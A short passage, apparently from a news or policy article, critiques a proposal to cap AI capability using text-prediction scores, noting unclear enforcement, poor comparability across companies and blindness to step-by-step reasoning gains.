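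The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies. The scores also miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a limit based on them alone would let a developer make a model much more capable without triggering new requirements.
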